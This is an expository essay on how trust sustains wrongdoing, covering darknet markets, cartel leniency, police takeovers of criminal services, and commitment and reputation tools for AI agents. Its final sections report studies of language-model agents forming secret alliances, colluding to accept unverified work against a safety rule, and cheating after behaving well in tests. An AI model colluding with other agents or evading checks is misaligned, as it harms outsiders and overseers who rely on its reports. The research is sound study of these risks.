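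Zambiasi (2020), in *Drugs on the Web, Crime in the Streets*, used the sudden closures of large darknet markets to test whether online sales replace street sales. In daily American data, drug-related crimes rose by 5 to almost 10 percent just after a closure and returned to their earlier level within ten days. This suggests that some buyers or sellers briefly moved to the streets. Thefts, assaults, homicides and prostitution did not change.

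The result supports the idea that some online sales replace street sales, but it does not show that online sales make the streets safer. However, a week or so of extra street dealing may be too little to start a turf war, so a slower effect is still possible. Recorded drug crimes also depend on what the police choose to pursue.

Overdoses are another possible harm, mainly to users and their families. In July 2017 the authorities shut down the darknet markets AlphaBay and Hansa, and payments to such markets fell by about 60 percent. If street drugs are less predictable, deaths might have risen as buyers went back to them. Stanley (2026), in *Does Shutting Down Dark Web Markets Kill People?*, examined monthly American overdose deaths from 2015 to 2019 and found that their growth slowed after the closures. This counts against the idea that online markets had been preventing many deaths, but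 it is only weak evidence that they had been causing them, because a national trend has many causes and the study had no comparison group.

Neither study measured whether people take more drugs because they can buy them online. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether ratings for drug sellers do more harm than good.

### When trust adds to the harm

Trust among wrongdoers makes outsiders worse off when it expands an activity that harms them, they have no good way to respond, and the alternative would have been no worse. Expanding the harmful activity may not mean selling more. A cement cartel harms its customers by selling less, whereas a drug cartel that sells less may spare outsiders.

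How far the harm goes often depends on whether outsiders can respond. A gang that charges too much at a roadblock loses traffic, and cartel customers can sometimes find a new supplier. The Salvadoran distributor had less choice because it had contracts to deliver, and the people at the end of the chain needed food and medicine. People whose bank details are for sale on a guarantee marketplace usually do not know it. Fraud therefore seems to meet the first two conditions easily. It probably also meets the third, since it is hard to see what worse crime escrow prevents, although researchers have not measured how much fraud would occur without escrow.

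The third condition is the most disputed, because people disagree about what to compare criminal control with. Life in a favela under the PCC may be better than life during a gang war but worse than life with honest police and working courts. Pantaleão, whose findings are the most favorable to the gang, warns governments not to treat those findings as a reason to tolerate criminal control. Buchanan's case for leaving a criminal monopoly alone is strongest where the state has nothing better to offer, but those are also the places where a powerful gang can most easily prevent the state from improving.

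## What happens when authorities attack trust among wrongdoers

Police and regulators sometimes attack the arrangements that let wrongdoers rely on each other. If this trust infrastructure causes harmful cooperation, damaging it should lead to fewer deals and fewer people hurt. But most attacks do more than damage trust. An operation that frightens a market's sellers may also put some of them in jail, which would reduce sales even if the rest trusted each other as before. Price-fixing allows a better test because the law can give cartel members a reason to fear each other without catching anyone.

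### Why a cartel member confesses

A leniency program spares or reduces punishment for the cartel member who reports first. Since 1993 the United States has given automatic immunity to the first firm that confesses before an investigation begins, and many other countries have adopted similar rules. Cartel members already watch each other's sales for signs of cheating. Under a leniency program, they must also worry that a partner will cheat and then report the others to escape the fine.

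Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) studied this worry with a laboratory game in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*. Two firms earn 100 points each per round if they compete and 180 each if they agree on a high price and keep to it. If one secretly undercuts the other, it can earn 296 and leave its partner with 20. If both undercut by the same amount, each gets 171. Each round has an 85 percent chance of being followed by another, so earning 180 in every round is worth 180/(1 − 0.85), or 1,200 points on average. If the firms compete for the rest of the game after any betrayal, those later rounds are worth another 567 to each firm. The fine for a cartel is 1,000, but the authority discovers it only if a member reports it.

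One firm's expected total then depends on what both of them do:

| | Partner keeps to the agreement | Partner betrays it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the agreement, no leniency | 1,200 | 587 |
| Undercut, no leniency | 863 | 738 |
| Keep to the agreement, leniency | 1,200 | −413 |
| Undercut and report, leniency | 863 | 238 |

In the last row, two firms that report each other pay half the fine each. Leniency takes nothing from two faithful partners, and a firm that is sure of its partner still does best by keeping to the agreement. But a firm that trusts the wrong partner now ends up with −413 instead of 587. If p is the probability that the partner will keep to the agreement, a firm should keep to it when

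337p ≥ 151(1 − p) without leniency, and 337p ≥ 651(1 − p) with it.

It needs to be 31 percent sure of its partner in the first case and 66 percent sure in the second. If the fine were 200 instead of 1,000, leniency would raise the required confidence only to 43 percent.

In the standard economic theory of deterrence, the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities detect the crime. That chance is zero here, so the theory predicts that even an enormous fine will deter nobody.

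### Students who stopped trying to collude

Bigoni and colleagues had 256 students in Rome play versions of this game. The students played in anonymous pairs for at least 20 rounds and changed partners whenever a game ended. In each round they could choose to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. After setting a price, a player could report the cartel before the partner saw it. The researchers counted how often players tried to start a discussion when not already in a cartel.

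When players faced a fine of 1,000, leniency was available and the authority had no chance of detecting them, the rate of attempts was nearly 50 percentage points lower than with no antitrust law and 26 points lower than with the same fine but no leniency. In all 20 cases where a player under leniency undercut the agreed price, the player reported the cartel at the same time, whereas almost nobody did so without leniency.

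Adding a 2 percent chance of detection made little difference to attempts under leniency, but reduced them by 16 points without it. This suggests that players under leniency were more afraid of each other than of the authority. The fine also deterred some players when there was neither detection nor leniency, perhaps because the instructions described cartels as illegal. Players with and without leniency both read that description, so it can't explain the 26-point gap between them.

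Since the experimenters set the rules, this is causal evidence that leniency discouraged collusion by making betrayal more dangerous. But they ran only one session of 32 students for each set of rules, so one unusually suspicious group could have affected a comparison. Students who lose a few euros may also behave differently from executives who could go to prison.

### Fewer cartels but not always lower prices

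Customers care about prices more than about the number of cartels. In the experiment, the competitive price was 3 and the most profitable joint price was 9.

| Rules | Average price when players had discussed prices | Average price overall |
|---|---|---|
| No antitrust law | 4.87 | 4.27 |
| Fine of 1,000, no detection, no leniency | 6.76 | 5.19 |
| Fine of 1,000, no detection, leniency | 7.93 | 4.70 |
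| Fine of 1,000, 2% detection, no leniency | 5.99 | 4.15 |
| Fine of 1,000, 2% detection, leniency | 7.22 | 3.77 |

The cartels that formed despite leniency charged much more. When the authority never detected anything, average prices were higher under leniency than with no law. Average prices fell below that level when there was a small chance of detection.

Some of the increase may come from selection, since only pairs who trusted each other strongly would risk forming a cartel under leniency. But leniency may also help the cartels that do form stay together. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009), an earlier paper from the same project, suggested that players were less inclined to cheat because they expected harsher times after a betrayal. Prices finally fell when the experimenters paid players for reporting.

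Cartel members can also use the authority as an enforcer. When the fine was only 200 and there was no leniency, players tried to form cartels 59 percent of the time. When the experimenters removed the option to report, the rate fell to 32 percent, probably because a betrayed player could no longer threaten to report the cartel and make both sides pay the fine. Criminals use compromising secrets to bind each other in much the same way. With a fine of 1,000, the threat was less believable because carrying it out would have cost the betrayed player far more than the betrayal did.

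Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, showed in a model that firms colluding in several products may also exploit leniency by forming "sacrificial cartels" in minor products and confessing to those, which can make a conviction in a more valuable product less likely. How many firms do this is unknown.

### Leniency outside the laboratory

A rise in cartel discoveries could mean either better detection or more collusion. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem by modeling how discoveries should change over time. If a leniency program helps authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because fewer cartels are left to find. Miller applied the model to every American cartel case over 20 years and found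 a pattern consistent with both effects.

This is a before-and-after comparison within one country, so anything else that changed American cartel enforcement around 1993 could have contributed. The economist Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency program, from 1996, made collusion harder, although his data did not cover the period after the program's important 2002 revision. Leniency can also overload an authority with confessions and leave it less time to look for cartels itself. Bigoni and colleagues consider this less worrying if fines are high, but in their experiment prices were lowest when leniency was combined with some independent detection.

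### Why closing a market seldom stops the trade

Closing a darknet market destroys its escrow accounts and ratings, but trade recovers quickly. In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020) followed Bitcoin payments around 24 unexpected closures, some by police and some by operators who stole their users' money. Total trade dropped after each closure but recovered within nine days on average, and half the time within three. Users who moved to another market had typically traded ten times as much as those who did not. About two thirds of those who moved went to the same market, usually the largest.

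Sales increased after the police closed Silk Road and again after they closed Silk Road 2.0. The sociologist Isak Ladegaard linked the growth to media coverage, which may have attracted customers. This is another before-and-after comparison, so it is better evidence of the trade's resilience than of what trade would have been without the closures.

Sellers keep their encryption keys when a market closes. After the FBI seized Silk Road in 2013, according to *Online Black-Markets*, sellers kept their reputations because buyers checked that their keys had not changed. Norbutas and colleagues followed more than 7,500 seller accounts on Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay over three years. The sellers who chose to take their identity to a new market were mostly successful ones, and their past record gave them an advantage over newcomers there. Evolution's former sellers still had to cut prices for about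 three months, so they carried over only part of their reputation.

Enforcement can make it easier for sellers to carry their reputations from one market to another. In *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues describe work by Ladegaard in which a crackdown led many markets to adopt systems for verifying a seller's identity. Sellers could then move more easily, and the markets became less independent of each other. Ouellet and colleagues also tracked 979 seller names across 17 stolen data markets around the closure of DarkMarket, one of the largest, in early 2021. Sellers kept moving between markets along the routes that others had taken before the closure.

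Sellers also watch what respected competitors do. When the Swedish market Flugsvamp 3.0 closed, its sellers rejected a successor called Flugsvamp 4.0 and moved to Archetyp, a German-run market. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* found that the sellers with the most daily sales tended to move first, and forum discussions suggested that others followed their example.

The extra street dealing that follows a closure is also brief. Zambiasi (2022), in the published version of his study, found that marijuana-related crimes in the United States rose by about 5 percent after closures, but the increase disappeared within eighteen days. This is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on closures, because he compared the days just before and after several unexpected ones, and other causes are unlikely to have coincided with them all.

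### A market run by the police

On June 20, 2017, Dutch police secretly took control of Hansa, a market where, according to WIRED, 3,600 dealers offered more than 24,000 drug products at its height. Two weeks later the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it. Many AlphaBay users assumed that its operators had robbed them, so they moved to Hansa, where the number of users rose eightfold. The police turned off the encryption of private messages so that they could read buyers' addresses. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) reports that the police watched about 1,000 transactions a day for 27 days and collected 10,000 postal addresses.

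On July 20 the authorities closed Hansa and revealed both operations. Dittus (2017) observed in *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* that the authorities had planned the sequence to spread distrust. TalkingDrugs, a site that criticizes drug enforcement, quotes them as saying that they wanted users not to feel safe on any darknet market.

To see whether this worked, van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined all 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the largest remaining market, in July and August 2017. They looked for each seller's earlier accounts using a search engine for darknet sellers. Half had previously sold on AlphaBay but not Hansa, 8 percent had sold on both, and only 2 percent had sold on Hansa alone. The search found no earlier accounts for the other 40 percent.

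AlphaBay was bigger than Hansa, but not by enough to explain this. By Cuevas and Christin's count, it had fewer than five times as many sellers, but about 25 times as many of the newcomers came from AlphaBay alone. The timing also points to the police takeover. Right after the announcement, arrivals from Hansa stopped growing and more sellers with no known history appeared. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think that many of these were experienced sellers who had abandoned their names and keys, losing their reputations and regular customers. They identified a few who had tried this but reused an old email address.

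Some of the unknown sellers may really have been beginners, and some Hansa sellers may have quit or been waiting to see who would be arrested. The study compares sellers' behavior after two closures only weeks apart, has no comparison group that the police left alone, and covers just six weeks after Hansa's closure. People kept using these markets after the operation. Dream Market had been gaining about 20 users a day and then gained more than 60 a day. ElBahrawy and colleagues' data show total darknet trade growing until about the end of 2018.

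Users' comments suggest that they were shaken but not ready to leave. Bradley and Stringhini (2019), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, read discussions on two Reddit forums. After AlphaBay disappeared, only nine of the 132 comments about whether to go on trading mentioned quitting or taking a break. After the police revealed their role, about 15 percent of the comments that stated a plan came from people who said they would stop. Others said they would make only small purchases directly from sellers they already trusted. Many suspected that the next popular market would also be run by the police, which made it hard to recommend one. The comments are not a survey, and they exclude anyone who left without posting.

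### LockBit's bad name

In February 2024, British police used a similar approach against LockBit, a gang to which the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* attributes a quarter of the previous year's ransomware attacks. LockBit's affiliates gave its operators 20 percent of each ransom, according to the security company Trend Micro. The police took over the gang's website and published information about LockBit there in the gang's own format. Affiliates who logged in saw a message saying that the police had their details. The police also hinted that LockBit's leader had been talking to them. Security Affairs' *More details about Operation Cronos that disrupted Lockbit operation* reports that the police shut down 28 servers belonging to affiliates.

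The commentator Bassill noted that LockBit was back online within a month and claiming new victims. But in May the National Crime Agency said that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent and that active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. Researchers at Trend Micro, whom Duo quotes, concluded that undermining the gang's business model had done more than a technical takedown would have.

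That conclusion is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish it. The police seized servers, obtained decryption keys and arrested people while also damaging LockBit's reputation, and Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes further arrests that autumn. An affiliate who left LockBit could also attack the same hospital for another gang. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments to all gangs fell by about a third in 2024, which suggests that other gangs did not fully make up for LockBit's decline, though victims' growing reluctance to pay may explain part of the fall. It is also hard to isolate the effect of lost trust in the 2026 seizures at Xinbi Guarantee, because they took money from the marketplace as well as making its guarantees less believable.

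### The FBI's phone company

The FBI had already tested criminals' trust in their suppliers with ANOM, an encrypted phone service that it secretly ran with help from the Australian police until June 2021. A developer who had planned to sell such phones to criminals instead worked with the FBI and offered ANOM phones through distributors whom criminals already trusted. Users recommended the phones to people they did business with. When the authorities shut down a competitor, Sky Global, in March 2021, customers again moved to another service, and the number of active ANOM users roughly tripled, to about 9,000.

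The police read some 27 million messages and announced more than 800 arrests and the seizure of over eight tons of cocaine. These figures don't show whether traffickers shipped less afterwards or trusted each other less. American officials said they wanted to destroy criminals' confidence in encrypted phones, but they published no measure of whether they had.

### What these attacks cost other people

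The authorities had to earn criminals' trust before they could betray it. Hansa's customers made about 27,000 purchases, roughly 1,000 a day, while the police controlled the market. The police banned sales of fentanyl, a dangerous opioid, and forum users called this hypocritical. ANOM likewise gave traffickers a service they believed was safe, and some of the deals they planned on it might not have happened otherwise. Investigators could intervene when they read about a planned murder, but they could not stop every shipment without revealing the operation.

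Criminals who can no longer rely on trust may also turn to harsher methods. If the first accomplice to talk gets a reduced sentence, the others have a reason to threaten him or his family. Bigoni and colleagues' experiment could not test for this danger because the students who took part had no way to hurt each other. After the operator of the darknet market SheepMarket stole its users' money in 2013, the users worked together to identify him and published his name. Zambiasi found no increase in assaults or homicides after market closures, which is somewhat reassuring about drug sales but not about gangs whose members know where to find each other.

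Lawful people also use encrypted messages and anonymous browsing, and they may wonder whether the police run their provider. They have more reason to worry when investigators take over an existing service than when they sell one mainly to criminals, as with ANOM. Nobody has measured how much these operations reduce lawful users' confidence. The darknet users whom Bradley and Stringhini studied responded to the Hansa takeover by recommending stronger encryption and harder-to-trace currencies, so the main targets may have adapted better than bystanders. Leniency programs largely avoid this problem, because a firm that can no longer safely rely on a partner in an illegal cartel can still trust that partner to honor a lawful contract.

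## Commitment and reputation tools for AI agents

A company whose AI agent buys data from a stranger's agent faces some of the same problems as a darknet buyer. It may know little about the seller beyond a name, and a purchase of a few cents is too small to sue over. Researchers and software developers have proposed several ways to make such agents' promises believable. Some exist only in theory or in laboratory games, but one system already holds records of more than 170,000 agents.

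### Programs that read each other's code

Someone who trades through a program can show his partner exactly how it will decide, which no smuggler can do with his own mind. Suppose the thief and the buyer of stolen card numbers each write a program to make the trade, and each program can read the other before acting. Both men submit these two lines:

1. If the other program's code is identical to this code, cooperate.
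2. Otherwise, cheat.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls this program CliqueBot. When both men submit it, each gets 3 and the cardholder loses 6. If the thief submits anything else, the buyer's program cheats, so the thief gets 1 at most. Neither man can gain by changing only his own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium, a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. This works even if the two are strangers who trade once, with no reputation or deposit, as long as each is sure that the code he reads is the code that will run.

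Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this equilibrium is fragile because both sides must submit exactly the same program. They describe a sturdier equilibrium in which each program cooperates 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but after about 100 steps on average one of them cooperates at random and the rest of the chain copies it. A program that always cheats against this one gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.04, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

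A third design cheats unless it can prove, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate. The computer scientist Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of it cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself.

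Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this suspicious program cheats a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will cheat. The trusting program cooperates and gets nothing. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "cheat" are exchanged. Exchanging the same words in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches for a proof either both succeed or both fail. Either way, the programs take opposite actions, so one cheats the other. The suspicious program cooperates only with a partner that it has proved will cooperate, so it cannot be the victim.

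Commercial agents seldom reveal this much, since a customer can question a company's model but usually cannot inspect the numbers that determine its behavior. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied agents with partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the possible stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. Testing a seller's agent therefore helps little if the agent can behave well in tests and cheat in the real trade. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. They treat this as a possible danger because, in their main application, agents that cooperate are colluding when they are supposed to be checking each other.

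Program equilibrium is still confined to theory and experiments. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), entrants in a 2013 tournament submitted programs that could read each other's code, but analyzing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may make this analysis easier. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that analyzed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

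### Contracts, mediators and deliberate forgetting

Agents that cannot read each other's code can instead agree on payments. Suppose the thief and the buyer sign a contract under which anyone who cheats pays the other 2.5. Cheating an honest partner then brings 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from an honest trade. Being honest with a cheat brings 2.5, which is more than the 1 from cheating him back. Each therefore does better by being honest, whatever the other does. The payment works like a bond, except that the victim receives it.

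A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money when set conditions are met, so it can collect a payment without a judge. The parties must first put the money under the contract's control, and someone must enter whether the goods arrived. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) examines whether language models can write their own agreements, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language.

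A mediator acts for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a rule everyone knows in advance. In the card trade, the mediator could cooperate for both men if both delegate, and cheat for the one who delegates if the other stays out. If one man delegates, the other then gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare this to drivers letting a navigation system choose their route. They believe they were the first to try mediators with language models.

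A buyer who inspects a list of card numbers and rejects it may still remember them, and neither a contract nor an escrow agent can make him forget. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes that the buyer's AI agent inspect the information inside a sealed part of a computer chip, which would delete the information if the buyer declined to pay. One of the paper's examples is an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to sell the KGB a list of American spies. The KGB will not pay before checking the names, and the seller will not reveal them before being paid. A buyer that could reliably forget would make the sale possible, which would harm everyone on the list. Suitable chips are already available, although researchers have found ways to extract secrets from them.

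Smart contracts are widely used, but mostly not by AI agents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) concludes that crypto and AI are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration".

### A public register of agents

Reputation tools have spread faster. A standard called ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026, and reached two other blockchains within days. It provides a registry of agents' identities and another of feedback from their customers, and it provides for a third, of independent checks on agents' work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains that the standard complements x402, a system that lets agents and other programs pay each other, because the registries are meant to help an agent decide whom to deal with.

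For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry up to May 13, 2026. The third registry had not yet opened.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
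| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

About 12,000 of the 173,000 registrations, or 7 percent, seem to belong to agents that offer a service. Many of the rest are placeholders, and owners created some of these in bulk. On Ethereum, 1 percent of owner accounts hold 58.5 percent of the agents.

The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and use it to rate them. Reviewers can attach proof that they paid for the service, but they do not have to. By contrast, a seller who faked a sale on Silk Road at least had to pay a commission. Scores are also hard to compare, because one reviewer may record how often an agent was online and another how often it succeeded.

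An agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so someone planning to cheat could buy a good record. Xiong and colleagues do not report cases of this. Their data end in May, and they sent their findings to the standard's developers, who may since have fixed some of the problems. As of May, the registry was in use as a directory, but a cautious buyer could not use it to judge whom to trust.

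### Six models, four games

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares several of these tools in the same setting. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They told each model only to maximize its own points.

One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each has an incentive to slightly undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits them all.

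Tewolde and colleagues had the models play each game once with no mechanism, and then with each of these:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80 percent after each round and could see their last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done recently. In an extended version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
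- **Mediation.** Each player proposed a mediator, the players voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
- **Contracts.** The players proposed and voted on payments between themselves that depended on their actions. The winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

Every model played every combination of opponents three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. On the scale below, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the highest-earning models.

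| Mechanism | Average payoff | Average after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, extended | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, basic | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, cheated almost all the time. Contracts raised payoffs the most, partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. The margins around the averages for repetition and mediation overlap, so it is unclear which of the two raised payoffs more.

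Payoffs also differed between models, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, the non-reasoning version of Gemini earned 114 percent of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude earned 56 percent. A player can earn more than 100 percent because contracts move money between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

Reputation did surprisingly badly. In this prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half, and here it was 80 percent. The models punished partners who had just cheated by cheating them at least 80 percent of the time. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Unlike on darknet markets, a good record was therefore worth less than a blank one, and an agent that could change its name might have gained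 by doing so.

Showing the models more of their partners' history slightly worsened the results. The problem may therefore be how these models used the records, and newer models may use them better. For now, CoopEval gives more reason to expect cooperation from enforceable contracts than from ratings.

### A theorem about the players

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that these mechanisms can in principle support cooperation in a wide range of games. Their theorem starts with an outcome s* in which no player can gain by changing only his own action, such as mutual cheating. It then considers another outcome, a, that is better for everyone playing:

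uᵢ(a) > uᵢ(s*) for every player i,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff. Whenever this holds, the players can get the payoffs of a in an equilibrium under mediation or contracts. They can also do so under repetition or extended reputation if another round is likely enough. The proof relies on a threat: everyone follows the plan that leads to a, and if anyone departs from it, they all go back to s*.

In the trade in stolen card numbers, the buyer and seller each get a payoff of 1 if both cheat and 3 if both trade honestly, so the condition holds. The cardholder is not a player, so his loss does not affect whether the theorem applies. If he were counted as a third player, his payoff would fall from 0 to −6 when the other two cooperated, so the condition would fail and the theorem would not apply.

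The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because it is still an equilibrium for everyone to cheat under all four mechanisms. It also covers cooperation that helps outsiders, such as an agreement between two factories to stop polluting a river.

The CoopEval experiments did not test harm to outsiders. Everyone who could gain or lose points was a player, so a higher average payoff always meant that the affected parties were better off as a group. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their impact statement, where they warn that cooperation can take the form of collusion against others.

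### Secret alliances

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, May 2026) tested what happens when only some players get a tool. It used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what the cards are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses a challenge faces a growing risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

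An agent could accept a secret tool or refuse it without penalty. The tool was either a channel to one other player or a hint about strategy. The standard offer described the tool as unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted then chose a partner, and the tool became available only if the partner accepted too.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. The models' willingness to collude depended heavily on the wording of the offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49 percent of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hint 90 percent. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted at most 16 percent of the time.

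An alliance required both agents to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but chose Claude as its partner 97 percent of the time. Claude refused, so only 3 percent of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

Four small models then played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, agents with a secret channel challenged 31 percent of the time, down from 98 percent, and their scores rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Nearly three quarters of their secret messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance almost stopped earning points while its members kept earning them. The channel made rewards less equal in both games. On a scale where 1 means perfect equality, final equality fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup.

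Zeng and Rudzicz measured only the gap between allies and outsiders, which does not show whether the outsiders lost more than the allies gained. The results for the private channel are more informative than those for the hint, because the hint in Liar's Bar explicitly told allies not to challenge each other. Agents kept the pacts they made over the channel for many games, with no contract to bind them and no third party to punish betrayal. This suggests that agents may sometimes need only a private way to talk to sustain a pact.

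### Collusion that outlived its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) examined whether agents stop colluding once they have no reason to. Two agents checked computer code and then judged each other's work. A rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of the partner's checks. The logs ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message could hold only 200, so an agent that obeyed the rule had to reject everything. The reward favored accepting, because an agent received 10 points for judging correctly whether its partner had done the task properly.

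Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted. For each of three models, he saved the records of 15 pairs that had colluded twice. He then restarted each pair under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted after the restart.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
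| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and one agent is replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, and both agents' memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. But the agents' memories could keep it going.

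Replacing one agent was less effective than it appears in the table. The newcomers always rejected unverified work when there was no reward, but the agents they joined still accepted it in 56 to 99 percent of cases. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. Within five episodes, it had formed in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one experienced colluder, compared with 4 of 15 runs where both agents were new. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15.

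This persistence looks more like a habit than a bargain, because the agents went on accepting even when their partners gave nothing in return. A cartel member that similarly kept its price high while a new rival undercut it would lose money without gaining anything. GPT-6-Luna's agents had also never made an explicit agreement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about trust between agents, though it suggests that removing the incentive to collude may not be enough to stop collusion.

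The harm in this study was a broken safety rule, and Cahyono did not measure losses to anyone who relied on the work. When he let the agents send complete logs and planted errors in one partner's work, the colluders accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They checked properly once they were able to satisfy the rule they had been breaking. He also studied only pairs that had already colluded, which may make collusion look more durable than it usually is.

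### High prices without a promise

Pricing programs may not need trust tools to harm customers. Cahyono cites simulations in which programs that learned by trial and error kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. German gas stations provide evidence from a real market.

Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden pricing changes typical of software. In a 2020 working paper, they estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 9 percent on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption.

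If the software had only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too. The pattern fits programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other, although guessing which stations had adopted the software leaves room for error. The stations needed no contract, deposit or rating, but they did have good information because German law requires them to report price changes to a public database. Each program could therefore detect a rival's price cut almost immediately, much as Danish concrete makers could after officials published their discounts.

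Commitment tools might add little to collusion in a market like this, where the same few sellers watch each other every day. They could matter more where partners keep changing. Cahyono notes that pricing programs trained by trial and error tend to stop colluding when they meet a new rival. A contract could bind new partners from their first deal.

### Contracts that pay for crimes

When Ethereum was new, Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016) showed in *The Ring of Gyges* how "criminal smart contracts" could automatically reward people for crimes such as leaking confidential information. The person offering the reward and the person earning it would not have to know or trust each other.

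Allen and colleagues give the example of a reward for vandalizing the Washington Monument. Before acting, the vandal sends the contract a sealed description of a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon he plans to attach. The contract cannot read the description yet, and he can no longer change it. After the news reports the crime, he unseals the description, and the contract pays him if it matches the reports. A stranger cannot claim the reward, because nobody else could have known the detail in advance. The person who offered it cannot refuse to pay.

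Checking the news is the difficult step in using a smart contract to pay for a crime, because an ordinary smart contract cannot interpret an article. A language model can, which makes such contracts more practical than they were in 2016, unless the model refuses to help. Allen and colleagues still call them a future risk and describe no real case of a contract paying for a crime in this way.

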